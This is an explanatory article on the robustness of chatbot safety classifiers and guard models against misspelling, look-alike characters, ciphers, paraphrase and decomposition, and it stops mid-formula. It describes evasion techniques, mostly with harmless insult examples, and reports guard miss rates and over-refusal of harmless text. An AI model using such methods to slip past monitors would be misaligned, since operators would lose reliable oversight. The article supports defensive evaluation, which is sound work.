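# How well chatbot safety classifiers withstand rewording, altered spelling and split-up requests

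## What a screening classifier decides and how its robustness is measured

A screening classifier is a model that scores a text for some kind of harm and triggers an action when the score passes a threshold. Companies that run chatbots place these classifiers around the language model that writes the answers, and they also train that model to refuse harmful requests. Some screening classifiers are small programs similar to spam filters. Others are guard models, which are language models trained to screen chatbot traffic, such as Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. Users who want a blocked answer try to get past the classifiers, mostly by misspelling revealing words, rewording the request or splitting it into parts. A classifier's robustness is how well it still catches harmful texts after such changes. Published robustness results range from nearly useless to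 very good, sometimes for the same classifier, and much of that variation comes from differences in what researchers count.

### One message through the safeguards

A chatbot's first safety check is a classifier that scores the user's message before the chatbot starts to reply. Engineers call this step input screening or pre-generation screening. The guard model in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) does this screening. It outputs a safe or unsafe verdict and a score for each category of harm, and the application determines how to use them. A consumer chatbot and a research tool can therefore apply different thresholds to the same scores.

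A classifier can trigger actions other than blocking a message. In the pipeline of *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), each stage can block the message, allow it or escalate it to a slower model. This arrangement, known as a cascade, runs a fast check on all traffic and uses the slower model only for doubtful cases. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a milder option than blocking. When a classifier suspects that a user of the company's chatbot Claude wants spam or malware, Anthropic can steer the answer by adding instructions to the hidden text that sets the chatbot's behaviour. In a narrow set of cases, it stops the answer altogether.

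If the message passes, the chatbot generates a reply, which may itself be a refusal. *SoK* (2025), a survey of defences against attempts to talk a chatbot out of its rules, sorts those defences into checks before, during and after generation, and the checks during generation look at the model's internal state (a small classifier that does this is called an activation probe). Output screening then scores the reply, either alone or, with an exchange classifier, together with the prompt. OpenAI offers developers a moderation service that scores both the user's input and the generated output, but when a reply appears word by word, the scores arrive only once the whole text exists. A developer who displays the words as they are generated therefore shows them before they have been scored.

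Later review happens after the user has the answer, so it doesn't need to be fast. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives this as the reason its offline classifiers can outperform its real-time ones. Reviewers can also look at many conversations at once. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and examines the summaries together, which exposes some misuse that looks harmless message by message. The same step can clear false alarms. A classifier for nuclear weapons questions, run on real traffic, wrongly flagged conversations about news from the Middle East, and Anthropic identified the mistake from the summaries.

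A newer form of later review has Claude assess each conversation right after answering, without blocking anything. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, this self-assessment catches 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% is measured against the other classifier's flags, so it leaves out harmful conversations that both miss.

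### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A guard model produces words, and it is not obvious where a score would come from. Llama Guard, for instance, opens its output with either "safe" or "unsafe". Before a language model picks a word, though, it assigns a probability to every candidate, and the probability of "unsafe" can serve as the score. *TWGuard* (2026) derives its scores from these first-word probabilities, and *OpenGuardrails* (2025) builds an adjustable setting on them. For a text $x$ and a threshold $\tau$ between 0 and 1:

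$$s(x) = P(\text{first word is "unsafe"} \mid x), \qquad \text{flag } x \text{ if } s(x) \geq \tau$$

OpenAI's moderation service returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm, plus an overall yes-or-no flag. OpenAI advises developers to use the scores as signals for their own policy rather than as an automatic block. It also warns that policies tied to particular scores may need to be recalibrated whenever it upgrades the underlying model.

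Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, a guide to the comment software Talk, shows how a threshold leads to an action. The default threshold is 0.8 on a toxicity score from Google's Perspective API (which will close on 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). A commenter whose text scores higher gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the new version scores below 0.8, the software posts it; otherwise, a moderator decides. Commenters can therefore revise a text in response to the classifier's verdict, which is also what distinguishes an adaptive test from a fixed test set.

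Any threshold produces two kinds of error. For example, a hypothetical filter for mild insults might be tested on 1,000 comments that people have already labelled, 100 as insults and 900 as harmless.

| Threshold | Insults flagged (of 100) | Harmless comments flagged (of 900) | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 55 | 9 | 55% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 75 | 45 | 75% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 135 | 90% | 15% |

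Recall is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 catches 35 more insults but also flags 126 more harmless comments. If insults were rarer than one comment in ten, a larger share of the flags would be mistakes, but neither rate in the table would change. The tradeoff can be just as sharp in real guard models. In *ExpGuard* (2026), a test with financial, medical and legal prompts, the guard model Aegis-Guard-D caught 43.5% of the harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 1% and 75.4% at 5%.

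For a single number that does not depend on the threshold, researchers often use the AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Pairing each of the 100 insults in the invented data with each of the 900 harmless comments gives 90,000 pairs. If the insult has the higher score in 82,800 of them, the AUC is 0.92, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

A classifier can have a high AUC and still have poor recall. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set each of several monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless chat prompts and then gave them harmful requests in indirect wording. The guard model WildGuard had an AUC of 0.96 on these requests but flagged only 54% of them. Qwen3Guard had an AUC of 0.85 and flagged 40%. AUC averages over every possible threshold, including ones no company would use, such as those that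 would block a third of all harmless messages. Recall at a stated, low false-positive rate is therefore more informative for a working chatbot.

Even that figure depends on the test set as well as the classifier. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models in their default configurations on 1,445 prompts. Most of the harmful prompts were jailbreaks, which are written to get around a chatbot's rules. Qwen3Guard caught 82.0% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 8.8% of the harmless ones. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 caught 21.8% and wrongly flagged 2.7%. In Karne's test, the same version of Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of harmful requests worded bluntly and 15% of the same requests worded indirectly.

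### Three ways round a classifier

Character substitution alters a text's spelling, symbols or spacing, or swaps in look-alike letters, but leaves it readable to people. If a filter catches "You are a muppet", a commenter might try "You are a mupp3t". *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2025) tests 15 guard models on inputs that include typos and disguised keywords of this sort.

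Paraphrasing rewords the text but keeps its meaning. For example, "Whoever tied your shoelaces this morning deserves a medal" is still a mild insult, but contains no word a filter could flag.

Decomposition splits a disallowed task into requests that each look acceptable. For example, a student using a tutoring bot that may not write whole essays could ask for a thesis statement, then a sample paragraph on each of two arguments, and then a closing paragraph. Each request is ordinary homework help, but together the answers make an essay. A classifier that scores one message at a time cannot detect this, however well it understands each message. Detecting it requires a stateful monitor, which keeps a record of a user's earlier messages and judges them together. Young's test used only single prompts, so it did not measure robustness to decomposition.

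With all three, an altered text counts as an evasion only if it keeps its harmful meaning. Changing two letters of "You are a muppet" can produce "You are a poppet", a British endearment that the filter is right to let through. The evasion rate is the share of altered harmful texts that pass the filter and keep their harmful meaning. If a tester alters 100 insults and 40 pass, but 15 of those 40 are no longer insulting, the rate is 25%. A tester who didn't check whether the meaning survived would report 40%. A tester who first removed every text that was no longer insulting, the 15 that passed and perhaps 5 that the filter caught, would divide 25 by 80 and report 31%. Comparisons between papers easily go wrong when the papers calculate the rate differently.

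Checking that a reworded text keeps its meaning takes work, and rewording can make a text either more or less harmful. For *BELLS-O*, a benchmark of 33 screening systems, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) had a language model paraphrase their machine-written test texts to remove traces of the model that wrote them. The paraphrasing sometimes changed the exact meaning of the harmful answers, and it could make them more harmful by removing hedges. Karne had two language models and two human annotators confirm that each rewritten request kept its intent.

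### Harm in the words and harm in the answer

Whether an altered message is still harmful depends on the kind of harm the classifier looks for. A toxicity classifier looks for harm that the words do by themselves. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion, so toxicity is judged by its effect on a reader. This limits how far an insult can be disguised, because it no longer works as an insult if nobody recognises it.

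Questions about biology and chemistry have no such limit. A dangerous question can be polite, technical and free of alarming words, since the harm lies in what the answer would enable someone to do. Only the chatbot has to be able to interpret it. To test whether a reworded question is still harmful, a researcher therefore has to check whether an answer would give the user what the original question sought. OpenAI's list of categories contains both types, with "harassment" covering harassing language and "illicit" covering advice or instructions for illicit acts. Waibl and colleagues left hate speech out of their tests for output screening because hateful prompts are mostly statements, and a chatbot's reply tends to agree with them without adding new harmful information.

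Sometimes the text of a message is not enough to determine whether a classifier should allow it. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (SecureBio, 2026) describes 542 biology prompts that experts wrote and sorted into three tiers of risk. The middle tier covers topics that SecureBio thinks verified researchers should be able to ask about and others perhaps should not. A classifier that sees only the message cannot determine whether the sender is a verified researcher.

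### From passing the filter to a harmful answer

A message that passes input screening may still cause no harm, because the chatbot may refuse or give a vague or useless answer, or output screening may block the answer. Researchers take their measurements at different stages of this process. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) measures the share of 720 harmful prompts that get an answer. It counts a prompt as answered if a reply reached the user without a filter block and contained no phrases typical of a refusal. The paper describes this as a rate of non-refusal, and nobody verified that the replies were harmful.

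Karne sent 647 harmful requests to Google's model Gemma-4-31B-IT, collected eight replies to each, and counted a request as answered if at least one reply complied. This is a strict standard for the model, and a user who asks once would succeed less often. The model answered 12 of the requests in blunt wording and 340 in indirect wording. It refused 344 requests in blunt wording but answered them in a softer version. For 297 of these, two independent graders both judged at least one answer harmful, measured against the original request. The four guard models Karne tested let through between 153 and 321 of the 344.

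Karne argues from this that a monitor adds nothing by catching a request the chatbot would refuse anyway, and that its misses matter only on requests the chatbot would answer. This seems right for blocking but less convincing for later review, where a flag on a refused request still shows the company that an account keeps trying. Anthropic acts on patterns of violations by warning or closing accounts.

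Answers obtained by getting past the filter can also be of lower quality. Anthropic held a public red-teaming challenge, in which people looked for weaknesses in an earlier version of its classifiers by trying to get answers to eight test questions past them. It graded these answers for detail, and on seven of the eight questions they scored lower on average than answers from a model without safeguards. Participants usually moved on as soon as an answer reached the passing mark, as Anthropic points out, so the gap probably overstates how much the evasion itself reduced quality.

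Multiplying the share of requests that pass the filter by the share that the chatbot answers underestimates the overall risk, because the requests that pass the filter are also the ones the chatbot is more likely to answer. In Karne's figures for indirect wording, Qwen3Guard let 60% of the requests through and Gemma answered 53%, so about 32% would get past both if the two were independent. But Qwen3Guard caught only 26% of the requests that Gemma answered, so the share that got past both was about 39%. A test that measures the filter and the chatbot separately will miss this overlap.

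## Altered spelling and characters

For most language models, a program called a tokeniser first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and replaces each token with a number. A screening classifier learns from its training data which combinations of these numbers tend to appear in harmful text. Misspelling an insult changes its numbers, and the training data may contain few insults with similar combinations.

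### From letters to tokens

The insult "muppet" is an example. These token splits are invented, because every model family has its own list of tokens, but real ones look similar.

| Form of the word | Possible tokens |
|---|---|
| muppet | mup + pet |
| Misspelled: mupet | mu + pet |
| Spaced: m u p p e t | m + u + p + p + e + t |
| Look-alike letter: muppet with a Cyrillic "e" | mup + p + [Cyrillic e] + t |

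The last version looks normal on screen, but the tokeniser works from the numbers that the Unicode standard gives to characters, and the Latin and Cyrillic letters have different numbers.

Older filters used whole words as tokens, which made the problem worse. In a simple filter of this type, each word $i$ has a weight $w_i$, and the filter adds the weights to a constant $b$ and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1 with the logistic function $\sigma$:

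$$s(x) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_i w_i\Big)$$

Suppose $b$ is $-2$, "muppet" has a weight of 3.5 and the other words in "You are a muppet" have a weight of 0. The sentence scores $\sigma(1.5)$, or 0.82. A misspelled "muppet" is not on the list, so the filter treats it as an unknown word. If unknown words also have a weight of 0, the score falls to $\sigma(-2)$, or 0.12.

A classifier can even treat unknown words as evidence that a text is harmless. In *All You Need is "Love"* (2018), Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues tested several hate-speech models on tweets that were offensive but not hateful. One model correctly classified 89% of them as not hateful, far more than the others did, because its vocabulary was small. On average, over 40% of the words in each tweet were unknown to it, and it had learned in training to associate unknown words with harmless text.

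Current language models rarely meet a completely unknown word, because they can build almost anything from smaller pieces, but those pieces may be rare. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) measured the effect of look-alike characters on a detector of AI-written text, which does a different task from a safety classifier but has the same weakness. The detector caught every unaltered sample. It missed 13% with 5% of the characters replaced, about 15 per text, and 41% with 20% replaced. It missed no more than that at 30%.

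### The early tests of Perspective

*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) was the first published test of this kind on Perspective, Google's toxicity scorer, and came soon after the tool's demonstration site opened. On 24 February 2017, the researchers took nine phrases from the site that scored between 79% and 91%. Misspelling the abusive words or breaking them up with punctuation or spaces lowered all nine scores to between 2% and 20%. Adding "not" to the original phrases reversed their meaning, but the scores stayed between 65% and 84%. The score evidently depended much more on individual words than on the sentence around them.

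Most misspelled or random words scored 34%, which looks like a default for unfamiliar words. The attack tried changes until one succeeded, so its nine successes out of nine do not show that any typo would have worked. Hosseini and colleagues noted that Perspective was somewhat robust to random misspellings. But a change that worked on a word in one phrase was likely to work on the same word in another, so users could have collected and reused successful spellings.

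A year later, Gröndahl and colleagues tested seven hate-speech models and Perspective on automatically altered text. Their best combination of alterations, which included adding an innocuous word, completely defeated the word-based models and considerably weakened Perspective. Models built on short runs of characters did better, although their performance also fell. These models can still use the unaltered parts of a word. For example, "muppet" contains four runs of three letters: mup, upp, ppe and pet. Changing the "e" destroys the last two but leaves the first two intact.

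Google's Jigsaw unit took this idea further in a new version of Perspective. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with no fixed vocabulary, which receives the bytes that encode the text and learns how to group them. The researchers compared the new model with three others, including the existing Perspective, on English comments with between 0% and 50% of their letters disguised. All four performed about equally on clean text. The new model did best at every level of disguise, but its performance fell too. Further training on comments with 30% of their letters disguised brought its AUC on such text back to 0.86, while a comparable model with a fixed vocabulary reached 0.845.

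Jigsaw launched the model in December 2021 for ten new languages only, and planned to move English and the other existing languages to it later. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, still found "troubling shortcomings" using a new set of difficult comments. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) reports no significant improvement since the 2017 test, but its experiments cover negation, so it is weak evidence on spelling.

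### Fifteen guard models under altered text

Guard models have two advantages over word-based filters. They start as general language models, whose training text includes plenty of typos, and they can use the rest of a sentence to work out a damaged word. The test by Bassani and Sanchez, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, shows how far this gets them. The two researchers took 100 blatantly unsafe prompts and altered them in four ways:

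- Typos: one slip per keyword, such as a missing letter or a neighbouring key.
- Keyword camouflage: six kinds of deliberate disguise, including extra punctuation, split words and look-alike symbols.
- Ciphers: the whole prompt in one of three well-known codes.
- Veiled expressions: euphemisms and hints, which the researchers wrote by hand because automatic methods often changed the meaning.

The table gives the share of unsafe prompts that the models missed. The first and last columns are averages of the published figures for each model.

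| Change | All 15 models | Llama Guard 3 8B | IBM's four Granite Guardian models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| Typos | 31% | 20% | 2% |
| Keyword camouflage | 42% | 32% | 3% |
| Ciphers | 92% | 100% | 86% |
| Veiled expressions | 30% | 32% | 6% |

Compared with unaltered prompts, the average model missed another 24 in every 100 prompts with typos, 34 with camouflage, 85 with ciphers and 23 with veiled expressions. The figures for typos, camouflage and ciphers assume a persistent user, since a prompt counted as missed if any one of several variants got through. When the same variant was used for every prompt, the average miss rate was 11% to 20% for typos, 13% to 28% for camouflage and 52% to 82% for ciphers, depending on the variant. Each prompt had only one veiled version, so the 30% miss rate for veiled expressions is more comparable with these lower figures, and it is higher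 than the rate for any single kind of typo or camouflage. Veiled expressions consist of normally spelled words, so their success has to do with rewording rather than tokens.

The four Granite Guardian models do very well on altered harmful prompts, but they also flag many altered harmless ones. Bassani and Sanchez made the same changes to 100 safe requests. The models had wrongly flagged between 1% and 3% of the originals. Their average false-positive rate rose to between 17% and 34% with typos, depending on the kind of typo, and to 94% with look-alike symbols. Bassani and Sanchez conclude that the models have learned to treat camouflaged words as unsafe whatever they mean. None of the other 11 models flagged more than 3% of the safe requests with typos. A company whose users type on phones or write in a second language could hardly use a filter that blocks a fifth of misspelled messages.

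Several models classified nearly everything written in a particular cipher the same way. One Granite Guardian model, for example, flagged every Morse code prompt, safe or unsafe. A model that does this has not decoded the messages, and a company could get the same result more cheaply by blocking or escalating any message that looks encoded, though this would annoy people with innocent questions about codes.

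These miss rates count the altered prompts that classifiers failed to flag, whether or not a chatbot could have understood them. Bassani and Sanchez point out that most chatbots can understand prompts with such changes, but they did not send the altered prompts to a chatbot. This matters most for ciphers, because a message that the chatbot cannot decode does no harm. The prompts were also all in English and unusually easy to recognise as unsafe. The researchers warn that a good result on these prompts does not prove robustness.

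### Twitch's AutoMod

A deployed filter can do much worse than the guard models. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) audited AutoMod, the machine-learning filter that the streaming platform Twitch offers for live chat. They ran the audit through private channels in December 2024 and January 2025. To test robustness, they chose 50 sensitive terms and had the language model GPT-4o write sentences using each term in its normal spelling and in each of six altered forms.

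AutoMod blocked every sentence with normal spelling. It blocked 42% when the term had a different spelling with the same sound, 22% with added spaces, 20% with added punctuation, 14% with a combination of methods, 4% with some letters masked and none with the letters reversed. The result for reversed letters is the least worrying, since many readers would not recognise a reversed word in a fast-moving chat. Shukla and colleagues report no check on whether people could still read the altered terms, so some of the unblocked sentences may not be real evasions. For a few very common slurs, AutoMod caught every alteration except reversal.

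Other parts of the audit explain the steep fall. The researchers took 110 offensive messages without slurs that AutoMod had let through and replaced the names of groups with slurs. AutoMod then blocked all 110. Even at a medium setting, it also blocked 89.5% of harmless sentences that used sensitive terms in an educational or supportive way. A filter that depends this heavily on particular words has few other signals to use when their spelling changes. In that respect, AutoMod is more like the 2017 version of Perspective than a guard model.

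### Cleaning the text before scoring

The obvious defence is text normalisation, which means undoing the changes before the classifier scores the text. It usually combines several steps, each for a different kind of alteration.

Unicode normalisation converts characters that the standard lists as variants of one another to a common form. For example, it turns the extra-wide Latin letters used in East Asian typesetting into ordinary ones. It does not change a Cyrillic letter into the Latin letter it resembles, because the standard treats them as different letters. The cleaning program in *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), another detector of AI-written text, therefore has a separate table of look-alikes that covers Cyrillic, Greek and decorative Latin letters, though such a table corrects only the pairs it lists.

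The same program deletes invisible characters. Unicode has a category of characters that control layout, and one in the middle of a word changes the word's tokens without changing how it looks. Deleting the whole category solves this problem. The program also reduces each run of spaces to a single space, but this does not rejoin "m u p p e t", where every gap is already a single space. Rejoining it requires a rule that recognises a series of single letters as a word.

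Ordinary typos survive all of these steps. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, notes that Unicode normalisation does not repair inserted, missing or swapped letters. Every character in such a word is normal. The paper's strongest cleaning method replaces each instruction with the closest match from a fixed list of approved commands. A chatbot has no such list, so it would need spelling repair, which involves guessing. Hosseini and colleagues suggested a spelling checker for Perspective in 2017 but warned that it could increase false alarms. A checker that lacks the old-fashioned word "moppet" (a small child) might change it to "muppet".

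Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, measured how much cleaning altered text helps a small Polish classifier from the company Billennium. Their program replaces look-alike letters, rejoins spaced words, shortens repeated letters and turns digits and symbols back into the letters they stand for. They altered 520 harmful prompts in six ways and counted how often the classifier's decision differed from its decision on the original text.

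| Alteration | Decisions changed, raw text | Decisions changed, cleaned text |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Symbols for letters | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Added spaces | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Missing accents | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Several at once | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Average | 8.7% | 3.0% |

The classifier makes five decisions per prompt, one for each category of harm, and a decision can change in either direction, so not every changed decision is an evasion. The cleaning clearly works on single alterations but much less well on combinations, which a determined user would try. Górski and colleagues acknowledge that their program reverses changes they had made themselves. The perfect score on look-alike letters shows that the table contained the right pairs, but it is little evidence of how well the cleaning would work against someone who looks for a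 pair the table lacks.

Training on altered text is the main alternative. Ordinary typos also cause trouble for activation probes, which read the chatbot's internal state. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that a probe retrained on text with typos, changed capitals and changed punctuation had a recall of 94% to 98% on each kind of change, at a false-positive rate of 1%. This was still up to 4 percentage points short of full recovery, even though the probe had been trained on these kinds of change. Gröndahl and colleagues likewise found that such training helped but didn't fully solve the problem. The Granite Guardian results suggest that the training data should also include plenty of harmless text with odd spelling, or the classifier may learn to treat odd spelling as a sign of harm.

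*DeBERTa-ConPara* found that cleaning the training data removed the altered examples the detector would have learned from. The final version of the detector trains on raw text and cleans only the text it scores.

### Text in which unusual characters are normal

All these steps treat unusual characters as disguises. But such characters can be correct spelling in science and in many languages, and cleaning can then damage the text. The examples below follow from the cleaning rules. Neither Górski and colleagues, who worked with Polish, nor Bassani and Sanchez, who worked with English, measured how often such damage changes a classifier's verdict.

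Chemical names use Greek letters, digits, commas and hyphens to tell substances apart. A look-alike table that treats the Greek gamma as a "y" turns γ-tocopherol, a form of vitamin E, into "y-tocopherol". In caffeine's systematic name, 1,3,7-trimethylxanthine, the numbers give the positions of three groups of atoms on the molecule, but removing the punctuation runs them together as "137". The common form of Unicode normalisation that merges variant characters also turns raised digits into ordinary ones, so 10⁶, a million, becomes 106. Spelling repair is riskier still, because alkanes, alkenes and alkynes are different classes of compound, and a general dictionary might contain only one of them.

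Gene symbols look even more like disguised words. A rule that turns digits inside words back into letters could change TP53, a gene that suppresses tumours, into "TPSE". A rule that shortens repeated letters could reduce AAAS to "AS". Some filters also convert everything to lower case, as did all the models that Gröndahl and colleagues tested. This removes the conventional distinction between BRCA1, the human gene, and Brca1, the mouse gene.

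When honest users write in other scripts, the cleaning can garble their words the way an evader does on purpose. Every letter in "Сахар", the Russian word for sugar, has a Latin look-alike, so a look-alike table can turn it into "Caxap", which is not a word in any language the classifier has learned. Many programs strip accents by splitting each character into a base and a mark and deleting the mark. In Japanese, this turns かぎ (*kagi*, a key) into かき (*kaki*, a persimmon). Persian spelling uses an invisible character to separate parts of certain words, and deleting it runs them together. Górski and colleagues kept Polish accents because a program cannot always tell which word the writer meant once an accent is gone.

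Some of this damage is avoidable. A program can apply the look-alike table only to words that mix two alphabets, which protects the Russian sentence but not γ-tocopherol. It can also keep a list of gene symbols and chemical terms to leave unchanged. The cleaned text should go only to the classifier, so the chatbot still answers the question the user typed.

A more general precaution is to score both versions. If $n(x)$ is the cleaned form of the text $x$, the combined score is the higher of the two:

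$$s_{\text{both}}(x) = \max\big(s(x),\; s(n(x))\big)$$

At the same threshold, this catches everything that either version would have caught alone, so cleaning can no longer hide a harmful message by garbling it. But it also combines their false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages in raw form and 3% after cleaning, the combination flags between 3% and 5%, depending on how much the two groups overlap. The company then has to raise the threshold to restore its old false-positive rate, which loses some of the extra recall. Whether any gain remains depends on the traffic, and Górski and colleagues compared raw with cleaned text without testing the two together. A cascade could instead send a message to the slower model when the gap between its two scores is large, so that a chemist's unusual notation would cause a short delay rather than a refusal.

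## Rewording that keeps the meaning

Correcting spelling doesn't help a classifier catch a paraphrase, because a paraphrase uses only ordinary words. Whether the classifier still catches a reworded text depends on what it learned from its training examples, which have labels but no explanation of what makes a text harmful.

### How classifiers learn surface cues

Training adjusts a classifier's internal weights until its scores match the labels as closely as possible, and the classifier can use any feature of the text that helps. Suppose the training data for a mild-insult filter contains 100 insults and 900 harmless comments. The words "muppet", "wally" or "numpty" appear in 95 of the insults but only one harmless comment. A classifier that checked only for these three words would get 994 of the 1,000 labels right. Learning what makes the other five comments insulting would be much harder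 and would raise accuracy by only half a percentage point. The three words are surface cues, which are features of the wording that accompany harm in the training data but are not what makes a text harmful.

In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found a cue of this kind in WildGuard's training data. Of the 21,286 replies to harmful prompts in the dataset, 10,651 are refusals, all labelled harmless. Developers often collect harmless replies from a chatbot that refuses harmful requests and harmful replies from one that doesn't, so polite refusals appear almost only among the harmless examples. A guard model can then learn to treat an apology as a sign that a reply is harmless. In tests on nine guard models, adding a refusal phrase to a harmful reply sometimes changed the verdict to harmless, although the harmful content was still there.

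Surface cues cause false alarms too. The error analysis in *GLiGuard* (2026) found that the guard model's false alarms tended to be triggered by particular words regardless of context, although some of the test labels were debatable. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) found a similar problem in chat models trained to resist instructions planted in documents. One model refused about 70% of harmless texts with trigger words, including documentation on how to "ignore" whitespace differences between files. Another training method included harmless security documents, which narrowed the reaction mostly to texts about security. The resulting models refused no more than 7% of general texts with trigger words, but 45% to 65% of those about security.

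A simplified formula shows why a paraphrase can change the verdict in either direction. Let $m(x)$ be the part of the score that comes from the meaning of a text and $c(x)$ the part that comes from surface cues, with $\sigma$ the logistic function as before:

$$s(x) = \sigma\big(m(x) + c(x)\big)$$

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags a text when the sum is at least 0. Suppose "You are a muppet" has $m = 1$ and $c = 2$, for a score of 0.95. "You couldn't find your own feet with a map" makes the same point, so $m$ is still 1, but if its everyday words give it a $c$ of $-1.5$, the score is 0.38 and the insult passes. Rewording can also get a harmless comment flagged. "We watched Kermit and Miss Piggy on TV", with $m = -1$ and $c = -1$, scores 0.12. Changing it to "We watched the Muppets on TV" might raise $c$ to 2 and the score to 0.73, which is above the threshold. Real models don't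 keep meaning and cues in two separate sums, but the more a score depends on cues, the further a paraphrase can move it.

### Measuring flips with sets of paraphrases

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) measured this effect in six guard models. Its scores are probabilities that a text is safe, so higher means safer, the reverse of the scores used so far. One guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." a score of 0.41. Both are refusals, but with a threshold of 0.5 the model rated only the first one safe.

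For the main test, the researchers took prompts from ToxiGen, a machine-written dataset for detecting implicit hate speech. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, answered the prompts and produced several paraphrases of each answer. The same model checked whether each paraphrase kept the meaning, and the researchers discarded those that did not. The guard models then scored the original answers and the remaining paraphrases.

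The label flip rate is the share of original answers for which at least one paraphrase gets the opposite label. Pinneri and Louizos calculated it separately for answers that a guard model had rated clearly unsafe, uncertain or clearly safe.

| Guard model | Originals scoring 0 to 0.25 | Between 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.75 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50% | 83% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75% | 77% | 0.80% |
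| Granite Guardian 8B | 60% | 24% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 36% | 49% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 39% | 50% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53% | 51% | 0.49% |

Flips among uncertain answers are unsurprising, since a small change in score is enough to change the rating. Flips among clearly unsafe answers are more worrying. On average, about half of these answers had at least one paraphrase that the guard model rated safe. Many of the rates for the unsafe group are simple fractions such as 50%, 60% and 75%, so the group was probably small and the differences between models in that column may not mean much.

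The label flip rate also depends on how many paraphrases each answer has. If every paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of flipping the label, an answer with ten paraphrases would have a 40% chance of at least one flip. A rate of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half of all paraphrases flip the label.

Some of the flips may be correct because the paraphrase changed the meaning. In one of the published examples, "Don't let anyone in." scored 0.21 and its paraphrase "Prevent any unauthorized access." scored 0.90. The paraphrase would let authorised people in, which is some reason for a guard model to score it as milder.

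The main text reports that the judging model's precision (the share of accepted pairs that really had the same meaning) was over 90% on very similar sentences. The appendix gives a precision of only 64% at the threshold used in the experiment, on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Precision reached 92% only for the judge's most confident approvals, which covered 6.5% of the truly equivalent pairs. The 64% may be too low for this experiment, because only about a quarter of the test pairs were equivalent, whereas most paraphrases written on request probably are. If 80% of them were, a judge with the same error rates would be right about 96% of the time when it accepted one.

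Pinneri and Louizos also wrote refusals by hand, which avoids relying on an unreliable judge. Llama Guard 3 8B gave all 19 rewordings an average safety score of about 0.96 or higher, so rewording a refusal usually made little difference. But guard models receive the user's prompt as well as the reply, even when told to judge only the reply. With the least favourable prompt, 14 of the 19 rewordings scored at least 0.79 lower than the original refusal.

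### Reworded replies and reworded requests

All these tests reworded the chatbot's replies and left the users' prompts unchanged. The label flip rates therefore don't measure how often rewording would evade input screening, where the user chooses the words that the classifier reads. Karne's test is closer to that situation, and Llama Guard 3 lost most of its recall there when the wording was indirect.

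Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, found much smaller effects. They tested 19 guards for AI agents, which are chatbots that can use tools such as email or banking software. Before each action, a guard reads the user's request and the record of what the agent has done so far, then decides whether to allow it. The researchers reworded 58 requests in six ways, all in English, checked that each rewording still asked for the same task, and compared the guards' verdicts on the same 1,220 actions.

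Changing only the spaces in a request changed 12.7% of one model's verdicts, and a study that didn't measure this noise might have blamed the wording. Beyond this noise, rewording changed at most 1.4% of the verdicts of any general-purpose model and 3.5% of those of ShieldAgent, a guard built for agents. Translation had a larger effect on small guards. Translating requests into Amharic changed an average of 4.4% of the nine smallest guards' verdicts beyond the noise.

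These results probably differ from Karne's because the guards were judging different things. Demirkiran and Ernstberger changed the request but not the action under review, and the guard could often judge that action from the rest of the record. The strongest guard, Gemini 3.8 Flash, reached the same verdicts when the researchers removed the request. A classifier that screens a chatbot's input has only the reworded text to judge. Karne also moved from blunt to indirect wording, a bigger change than making a request more polite or casual.

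### Training a guard model to be consistent

The remedy that Pinneri and Louizos propose needs no human labels, since the guard model's own scores provide the training signal. It has four steps:

1. Generate paraphrases of each answer and discard those that fail the meaning check.
2. Score each set of paraphrases with the guard model, and select sets for training partly by how much their scores vary.
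3. Combine the scores in each set into a common target.
4. Train a small number of added weights to bring every score in the set closer to the target.

For $n$ paraphrases with safety scores $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and a common target $\hat{p}$, training reduces the average distance from the target:

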